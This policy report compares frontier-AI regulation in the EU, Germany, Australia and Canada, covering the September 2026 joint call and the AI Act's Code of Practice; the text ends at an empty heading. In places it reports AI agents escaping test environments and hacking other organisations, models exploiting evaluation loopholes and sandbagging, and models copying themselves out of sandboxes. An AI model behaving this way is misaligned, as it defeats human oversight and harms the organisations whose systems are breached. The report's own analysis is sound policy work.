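# Regulation of frontier AI models in Australia, Canada, the European Union and Germany

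## What the four governments signed, and what they are trying to control

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of its time. "Frontier" is a policy term with no agreed legal threshold. Companies in the United States and China develop most of these models, so governments elsewhere have to work out what they can require of foreign developers.

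On 21 September 2026 the prime ministers of Australia and Canada, the German chancellor and the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed a short joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September Call). Their legal positions are very different. The EU has binding rules in force for companies that develop frontier models, and these rules also apply in Germany. Australia's government has announced mandatory duties but has not yet published a bill. Canada relies on voluntary commitments by companies, and its bills on AI address other harms.

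### Models and products

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers. Its developer trains it with a program that processes enormous quantities of text, images and other data, adjusting the numbers little by little until the model predicts the data well. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total the training compute. Legislators use that total as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be.

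Models trained this way can be used for more than one purpose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" in much the same sense. It classes the most capable of these as "models with systemic risk" and places extra safety duties on their developers. This class is the closest that any of the four jurisdictions comes to a legal definition of the frontier.

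ChatGPT is a product built on the GPT models. To turn a model into a product, a company adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and often a connection to other software. If that connection lets the model carry out a series of actions by itself, such as running code or visiting websites, the result is an AI agent. A bank or a hospital can build its own product on a model that it had no part in training and cannot inspect.

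The two call for different rules. If a recruiter's screening tool turns away older applicants, the fault may lie in how the recruiter set up the tool and how much they let it decide, and an employment regulator can deal with the recruiter. But if the model underneath can find unknown security holes in widely used software, every product that runs on the model may inherit this ability, and the recruiter can neither measure nor remove it. The developer can at least try to do both before anyone else has access. (The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" once it places the model on the market under its own name.) Rules for products address the first problem but largely miss the second. Rules for models cannot replace them, because a developer cannot foresee what every recruiter will do with its model.

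### Which harms

The leaders referred only to "serious risks to safety and security". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the governments of Australia, Canada and Germany, together with the EU, named two more specific dangers: models that evade human oversight or act without permission, and models that help non-state groups make progress towards chemical or biological weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists cyber attacks alongside both. Canada signed the declaration that November, but the other three were not on the list of signatories at that date.

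A model that writes good code can also aid cyber attacks by searching other people's code for flaws and writing programs that exploit them. This makes skilled attackers faster and unskilled ones more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report, based on security analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. The companies are well placed to see what their customers do, but outsiders have little means of checking the figures.

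The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could guide someone without training through steps that used to require a specialist. The evidence here is weaker. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not show that the models provide such help, but it was enough to persuade companies with a commercial interest in releasing their models to add precautions.

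Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction rather than misuse because it does not require a malicious person. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. This problem affects the other two harms as well, and any government that bases its policy on testing has to account for it.

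This leaves legislators with what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm data, they may leave the public exposed. The EU legislated in 2024, while Australia and Canada have so far waited. The signatories disagree partly about which mistake is worse.

AI also raises questions of privacy, bias and fairness, which mostly come from particular uses of a model and have their own laws and regulators. They matter for this comparison mainly because Canada's bills focus on them.

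### The summer of 2026

Loss of control had been the hardest of the three harms to illustrate with real cases until July 2026, when OpenAI said that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. The leaders allude to these events in the September Call without naming a company; The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach as the well-known example. The break-ins were both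 cyber attacks and failures of control, but they had nothing to do with biological weapons. Because they happened while companies were testing the models, the obvious remedy of more testing reduces the risk only if the tests themselves stay contained, which the September Call does not address.

### What the September Call contains

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the statement as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. In the Finnish announcement of the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre argued that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, and that managing the risks requires political action. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown.

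*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (testing by qualified people who do not work for the developer), and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution for this purpose.

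The word "mandatory" is odd in the first of these because the leaders address it to companies. A test that a company imposes on itself is still voluntary, and only a legislature can require every developer to run one. The request to governments covers standards and transparency, but not the promise to legislate that one would expect. A government with a binding statute and one with a list of company pledges both signed, and both could do so in good faith.

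Signing the statement has no automatic consequences. It is not a binding international regulation, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, and it creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime. The leaders want states to convene when models cross capability thresholds, but the statement sets none. It also does not define a frontier model, "sufficient access" or a serious incident. Laws usually define a serious incident as an event that causes, or may cause, a kind of harm listed in the statute. Without such a list, each signatory can use the definition already in its own law.

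### Who signed and who did not

The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the EU's 27 member states are on the list. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission, which does not count as a signature by the other 19 member governments.

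The statement stayed open for further endorsements, and press counts soon varied. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed. But every signatory she names was already on the launch list, and counting Finland's two leaders as two countries would also give 21. A week after the launch, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still put the total at more than 20 leaders. The launch list remains the most reliable source for who has signed.

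Six large AI powers did not sign it: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The first two matter most because the leading developers are there. The Irish Times reported that President Trump told the UN the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", while China's ambassador accepted a role for the UN in governing AI. The signatories' own laws will mostly regulate foreign companies, which they can influence by controlling access to their markets.

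### Bletchley and Seoul

Much of the September Call repeats earlier promises. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north of London, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks" (the Bletchley Declaration, quoted in Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*). According to Quartz, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the summit had also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release. The summit also led to the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs.

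Six months later in Seoul, 27 governments and the EU made more detailed commitments. They promised to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, to make their risk-management frameworks compatible, and to promote credible external evaluation. Sixteen companies separately and voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. AI safety institutes were to do much of the technical work. These are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to compel companies. In the UK government's press release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promised closer cooperation among the institutes. Computer Weekly wrote that the governments' statement gave few specifics.

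More than two years later, the September Call still sets no thresholds and again treats external evaluation as a goal to work towards. The language has moved from voluntary pledges to "mandatory" testing, but fewer governments have signed. Each of the six absent powers had signed at least one of the earlier texts, China at Bletchley and the other five in Seoul. Such signatures have so far been a poor guide to what a government does next, which is a reason to look at the law instead.

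### Four signatories, three legal systems

The EU's AI Act applies directly in Germany, so the four signatories do not have four separate bodies of law on frontier models. The Act is a regulation, which Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. A directive, the other main form of EU legislation, sets a result that each member state must write into its own statutes. Once a provision of the AI Act applies, a developer in Munich has the same duty as a developer in Madrid, without any vote in the German parliament. If a German statute conflicts with that duty, German courts must follow the EU rule.

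Germany keeps some influence over AI regulation because its ministers negotiate and vote on EU legislation, and German law names the national authorities that supervise many products built on AI models. But the duties for general-purpose models are the same across the EU, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that have those duties. Chancellor Merz's signature is therefore evidence of what Germany may argue for in Brussels, but very little evidence of what a developer in Germany must do. No French leader signed at the launch, yet the AI Act applies in France exactly as it does in Germany.

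Australia and Canada are not subject to any supranational law comparable to the EU law that binds Germany. The September Call cannot bind companies in either country until a legislature there passes a statute. This report therefore compares three systems, those of the European Union (including Germany), Australia and Canada.

The four governments disagree on five questions: (1) which models and companies the rules should cover; (2) who tests the models, and how much access the testers get; (3) what a developer must report after an incident, and how quickly; (4) whether voluntary commitments are enough and, if not, whether a government can enforce a penalty against a company abroad; and (5) whether oversight should be international at all, given that the two countries with the leading developers have not signed.

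## The European Union: binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act is about products, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Its rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including one based in California.

Chapter V sets two levels of duty. The developer of any general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it and respect copyright. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Many of these duties begin when the developer places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU.

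### Duties for every general-purpose model

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell companies that want to build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material, using a template from the AI Office.

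A bank that builds on the model needs this information to know, for example, which tasks the model performs unreliably, and to meet its own duties under the Act. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, and the article does not specify how much information a bank can demand before that protection applies.

EU copyright law lets authors and publishers reserve their works from automated text and data mining. Developers must find and respect these reservations. The public summary gives rights holders some chance of checking whether a developer used their work. By late August 2026, more than 30 companies had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

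Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. If a company publishes a model's parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted) and lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, it does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other firms. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

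### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 51, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, sets the criteria for this class. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a certain amount.

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the phrase suggests. According to the definition accompanying *Article 55* in the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able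 to spread at scale through products built on the model. Age bias in a recruiter's screening tool falls outside this definition because a much weaker model could also cause it.

Article 55 adds four duties. Developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. They must secure both the model and the computers that hold it against intruders. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, lists the same four duties.

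The statute does not specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much. A company that wants to know whether it has done enough has to look in the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. It appeared on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright help developers comply with Article 53, while the chapter on safety and security is only for models with systemic risk.

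That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

For example, a developer's next model might be much better than its last at finding flaws in other people's software. This risk is called "cyber offence" in the Code, and a developer that has signed the Code must follow every step it requires for addressing that risk.

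### Cyber offence: from framework to analysis

The developer starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages risk. The framework sets out when the developer will run quick tests during training and which levels of ability, called tiers, it will watch for. It also outlines the protections the developer will add once a model reaches each tier. It must include an estimate of when the developer expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

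Next the developer lists the model's systemic risks. It identifies some itself, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, but the list always includes these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

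The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same text, includes the appendix that defines cyber offence. The definition covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by making such attacks significantly easier to start or significantly more damaging, for example by automatically finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. A model that can break into hundreds of hospitals at once is probably a systemic risk under this definition, unlike one that helps someone guess a classmate's password.

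The developer then has to write scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to lock hospital records and demand a ransom. The break-ins of July 2026 would need a different scenario. Because they were also failures of control, the developer would have to put the model through the process for both risks.

To analyse the risk, the company collects background information, for instance from incident databases and interviews with security experts, and then tests the model. Under the Code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must give it the tools it would have in real use. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate period for an evaluation team's work. As a rule, qualified outsiders must test the model too.

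The developer uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may give a percentage range for the likelihood and a range in euros for the damage, but a single word such as "moderate" is also enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore submit estimates that nobody can compare.

### Cyber offence: from decision to model report

The developer uses all of the above to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, it must have defined measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A lower tier might be the ability to write a working attack for a known flaw, and a higher one might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. These are only illustrations, because the Code leaves the content of the tiers to the developer.

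The company applies its tiers with a safety margin, in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protection, then identify and analyse the risks again and make a new decision.

Safety measures, one of two kinds of protection, limit what users can do with the model. To guard against cyber offence, the company could train the model to refuse requests for attack programs, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially give access only to vetted security firms. The measures have to withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests and run them without the developer's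 filters.

Security measures are meant to prevent theft of the model, because a thief would not be bound by the same safeguards. The company must name the attackers it defends against, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of its own, but no existing access to the company. The appendix lists measures such as encryption, background checks on staff, and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. A company is exempt from all these requirements if anyone can already download a more capable model.

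The developer records the process in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which it would no longer be. It contains the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read some of what the model produced. It also includes any available reports from outside testers, as far as confidentiality allows.

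The AI Office is entitled to this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full version may come up to 15 business days later, provided that the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. The company may redact only what national security law requires. This exception may never apply to most risks, but a government may well want to keep the details of a powerful cyber model to itself. Since most leading developers are American, the AI Office could receive the least information about the models it most needs to understand.

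After release, the company keeps monitoring the model, for example by searching known malware and online forums for signs of misuse. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. If a serious cyber breach involves the model, the company files a separate incident report within days.

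The Code also governs who inside the company does this work. The executive who monitors systemic risk, perhaps a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development, so the person who wants to launch the cyber-capable model cannot also check it. Someone else must assure the board that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this measure because it found that it needed clarification more than the Code's other measures on responsibility inside the company.

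### Who signed, and what a signature changes

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that about 26 companies had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere. The Commission does not explain the difference there, but it warns that new signatures can take time to appear. No Chinese developer of frontier models is on the list.

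Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta signed an EU code in July 2026, but PPC Land, an advertising trade site, notes that this was a separate code on AI-generated content.

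The Act imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign the Code, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Under Article 53, other companies must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, and Article 55 has the same rule for models with systemic risk. Meta therefore has to design its own method of managing cyber risk and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

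The Code gives companies less protection than its supporters sometimes imply. Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard, which is a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give more protection, because the Act presumes that a company which follows one complies with the duties it covers. The Code serves as a substitute until such a standard appears.

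Signing the Code probably matters more in practice than the legal text suggests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that the Commission would use the Code as the benchmark for compliance. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a developer to have either signed or complied with the three chapters in another way. His firm represents developers before the regulator, so he has an interest in making compliance sound difficult, but he has also seen the requests. If he is right, even a company that rejects the Code has to explain its compliance in the Code's terms.

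### The timetable and the Omnibus

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the delay was meant to give developers time to work with the AI Office, and Mätzler describes the office's approach in those months as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

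Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer grace period, until 2 August 2027. It covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the drafting groups gave as examples of the most advanced models when the Code came out. The exception matters less as newer models replace these, because a model first released in 2026 has had to comply from its first day in the EU.

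The EU amended the Act six days before enforcement began, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk products and simplified some procedures, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. It also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text labels every passage that the Omnibus amended, and Article 53 has no such label.

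| Date | What applies from then on | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | None |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties also cover models released before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

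As a result, the EU began enforcing its rules for model developers well before its main rules for the businesses that use the models. The developer of a model used in recruitment software can already be fined, but a recruiter whose software discriminates has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Other laws against discrimination already apply to the recruiter.

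### The Commission's case

The Commission argues that clear rules benefit developers as well as the public. It says companies that sign the Code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. That comparison is correct. The Code gives a developer that has never had to satisfy a regulator about cyber risk a list of steps to follow, although following them does not guarantee that the regulator will find it compliant.

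The rules also serve the single market. The Code's overarching objective lists improving how the internal market works first, before trustworthy AI, the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. If each member state wrote its own law on frontier models, a developer could face 27 definitions of an unacceptable risk. With one regulation and one supervisor, it prepares a single Model Report and can offer the model throughout the EU.

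The Commission also points out that the duties continue throughout a model's life. A one-off licence would give little information about a model that its developer retrains, connects to new tools or opens to millions more users after launch. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original safety case must assess it again before putting the changed model on the market, and some testing starts during training. The Commission and several members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the Act itself applies before a model reaches the market.

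Since the summer's break-ins the Commission has defended the Act more broadly. In *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said that Europeans can feel safe at home because of them. He said the rules had already forced companies to give information to regulators, but declined to give details. This shows that the AI Office has begun to use its powers, but not that any model is safer as a result, which nobody could expect to demonstrate within a few months of the first enforcement.

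### Developers as judges of their own risk

Under the Code, the company that wants to sell a model also defines the risk tiers, runs many of the tests, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), published by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, likewise describes signatories assessing whether a risk is acceptable and deciding on that basis whether to continue. A company with a rival about to launch has a reason to set the cyber tier a little higher than it otherwise would.

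The industry also helps set the standard by which officials will judge it. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers of such models currently accept as the best, so a bad practice that all of them share could meet the standard. The Code sets a stricter standard for model evaluations, the state of the art, which includes the forefront of research. Work by universities and public institutes can therefore raise that standard without the companies' agreement.

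In the Code's defence, a developer has to put its reasoning in writing, with test results and samples, for a regulator that can run its own evaluation and impose a fine. It cannot leave cyber offence off the list of risks, and it usually has to let outsiders test the model. Leaving the tiers to the companies is also practical, because they know their models best and the methods change so quickly that a cyber threshold written into law in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. The Code describes the search for effective methods as an evolving challenge.

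That defence depends on someone at the AI Office reading the reports critically and in time. A model does not need the office's approval before release, and the office may receive the report on launch day or, if it agrees, three weeks later. It must then find the weak points in an argument that a much larger company has spent months preparing. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs of the drafting groups asked for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. The entire office has about 125, according to The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough.

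Victims also cannot easily make up for what a regulator misses by suing. The EU shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their models, as Benifei and three other lawmakers complain in the same report. A hospital that loses its records in an attack can sue under existing law but may have trouble proving who was at fault.

The objection is therefore strongest at the moment of release, when the developer itself decides whether to release the model. The AI Office can correct a bad decision afterwards, but the correction may come too late if the model's parameters are already on thousands of private computers.

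### The burden on European firms

Meta's main complaint was that the Code restricts innovation. Companies that do sign EU codes have made similar complaints. When Google joined the code on AI-generated content in July 2026, it warned, according to PPC Land, that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification.

The rules could burden European firms in two ways. European developers have to pay for evaluators, security staff and lawyers out of smaller incomes than their American rivals have. European businesses that build on an American model may get it later than competitors elsewhere, or not at all, if the developer decides that the paperwork is not worth it. Both burdens are plausible, but their severity depends on costs and launch plans that only the companies know. Meta and Google have an interest in lighter rules, so they are not neutral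 when they speak for European start-ups.

The Commission can answer that the expensive duties apply to very few companies. The chairs wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. Small and medium-sized firms among them may send shorter reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Developers can skip some of the work for a new model that is no more capable than one that has already passed and brings no new dangers. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a free safety framework template that draws mainly on the Code and can spare a small company some of the drafting. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the Code, so they evidently preferred it to negotiating their own arrangement with the Commission, though they may still find it expensive.

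Chapter V gives businesses that only build on models a right to information and does not require them to test the underlying model. This may well be a net gain for a bank or a hospital.

This answer works as long as the class of models with systemic risk stays small, and the chairs doubted that it would. In July 2025 they warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it. If the Commission leaves the threshold where it is, more European developers will have duties designed for companies like OpenAI and Google.

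## Germany: EU rules for models, national authorities for everything built on them

Germany has no frontier AI law of its own. Under Article 88 of the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Member states supervise most AI systems, the Act's term for working software such as a chatbot, a credit-scoring program or the controls of a robot. A German law in force since 29 July 2026 determines which German authority supervises which system.

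### One hiring tool and its supervisors

Suppose a software firm in Leipzig uses a model from a developer in California to build a tool that ranks job applicants. A haulage company in Hamburg then uses the tool to decide whom to interview.

The Californian developer answers to the AI Office for the model, while both German companies answer to the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) for the tool. The agency also regulates telecoms and energy networks. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* lists certain AI systems for personnel management among the agency's new responsibilities, along with systems in critical infrastructure and education.

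| Problem | Who must answer for it | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not tell the Leipzig firm what the model can and cannot do | Californian developer | AI Office |
| The model can help criminals break into computers | Californian developer | AI Office |
| The tool ranks older applicants lower | Leipzig firm | Bundesnetzagentur |
| The employer does not explain the tool's part in a rejection | Hamburg company | Bundesnetzagentur |
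| The employer keeps applicants' data for too long | Hamburg company | Hamburg's data protection authority |

Enforcement gets harder when a fault in the tool comes from the model. If the model rates older people lower, the Bundesnetzagentur can make the Leipzig firm correct the tool or take it off the market, but it cannot order the Californian developer to retrain the model. It can request the developer's technical documentation. If it still lacks the information to finish investigating a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75 of the Act, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office may have no reason to do more, because age bias of this kind is not a systemic risk. The Leipzig firm would then have to work around the model's fault or find another model.

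The division also depends on who builds the tool. If the Californian developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office could supervise both the tool and the model.

The requirements for hiring tools have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the Bundesnetzagentur can mainly enforce the Act's transparency duties and its bans. One ban covers most software that infers people's emotions at work.

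### The implementing law

Germany's KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz (KI-MIG), or Act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI, applies to AI systems, according to the official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It names authorities, sets fines and requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test new AI products under supervision. It contains no duties for developers of general-purpose models.

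The law took effect almost a year after the deadline for member states to name their authorities. That deadline was 2 August 2025, as the government acknowledged in its bill, *Drucksache 21/4594* of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. heise online's *AI Act* attributes the delay to the collapse of the previous coalition and the elections that followed. The cabinet approved the bill in February 2026 and the Bundestag passed it on 11 June, according to *Drucksache 375/26* (2026) of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The Bundesrat considered it on 10 July. The law took effect on 29 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation entered into force* (2026).

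The delay left Germany without an authority to receive complaints under the Act. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025, and AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, pointed out in a statement in the Bundestag's lobby register that Germany could not effectively enforce them without such an authority. People can now complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about any AI system, and it must forward the complaint if another body is responsible.

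That will happen often, because the Bundesnetzagentur is only the default authority. The bodies that already check medical devices, lifts and other regulated products also check the AI in them. The financial regulator, BaFin, supervises AI that banks and insurers use directly in their regulated business, such as lending. Each state decides who supervises its own public bodies, so if a state university bought the Leipzig firm's tool, a state authority would supervise its use. For sensitive systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, the law creates an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur that takes no outside instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, so its independence depends on how well they separate their two roles.

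Inspectors may visit a company unannounced or test a product remotely through the interface that other software uses to connect to it. A company that withholds documents, or an employer that does not give a rejected applicant the explanation the AI Act requires, risks a fine of up to €50,000. German authorities can also impose the Act's own fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. They cannot fine public bodies, so the state university would not be fined for breaking the same rule as the Hamburg company.

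Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, presented the bill as "smart regulation" that gives companies legal clarity and avoids duplicate structures, according to the Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde* (2026). The same summary puts the yearly cost at about €15.9 million for the federal administration and €33.1 million for the states. In *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, warned that the AI Act was entering an already complex system of authorities and that the German law would decide whether the Act led to innovation or bureaucracy.

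The states wanted more centralised supervision, and in March the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products too. The final law left this to the existing product authorities, but the federal government and the states have since agreed to pool more of the supervision at the agency. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomes that agreement and calls for enough staff and equipment to carry it out. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they benefit if the system runs smoothly.

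### The cyber-security office

The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal office for information security, has a supporting role. If it suspects that a high-risk system is not secure enough, it informs the responsible authority, which decides whether to act. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur jointly write the instructions for checking the security of these systems, but BaFin writes its own for financial firms. The BSI also contributes to European technical standards and authorises the organisations that assess biometric systems such as facial recognition.

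Even these tasks are provisional, because they pass to whichever authority Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That authority could be the BSI.

If criminals stole a frontier model from its developer, the BSI could investigate the attack and warn German companies. But only the Commission could penalise the developer for poor security, because the AI Act's duty to protect the model from theft is in Chapter V. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reports that the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur form the core of AISI Deutschland, Germany's new AI safety institute.

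### From self-regulation to the September Call

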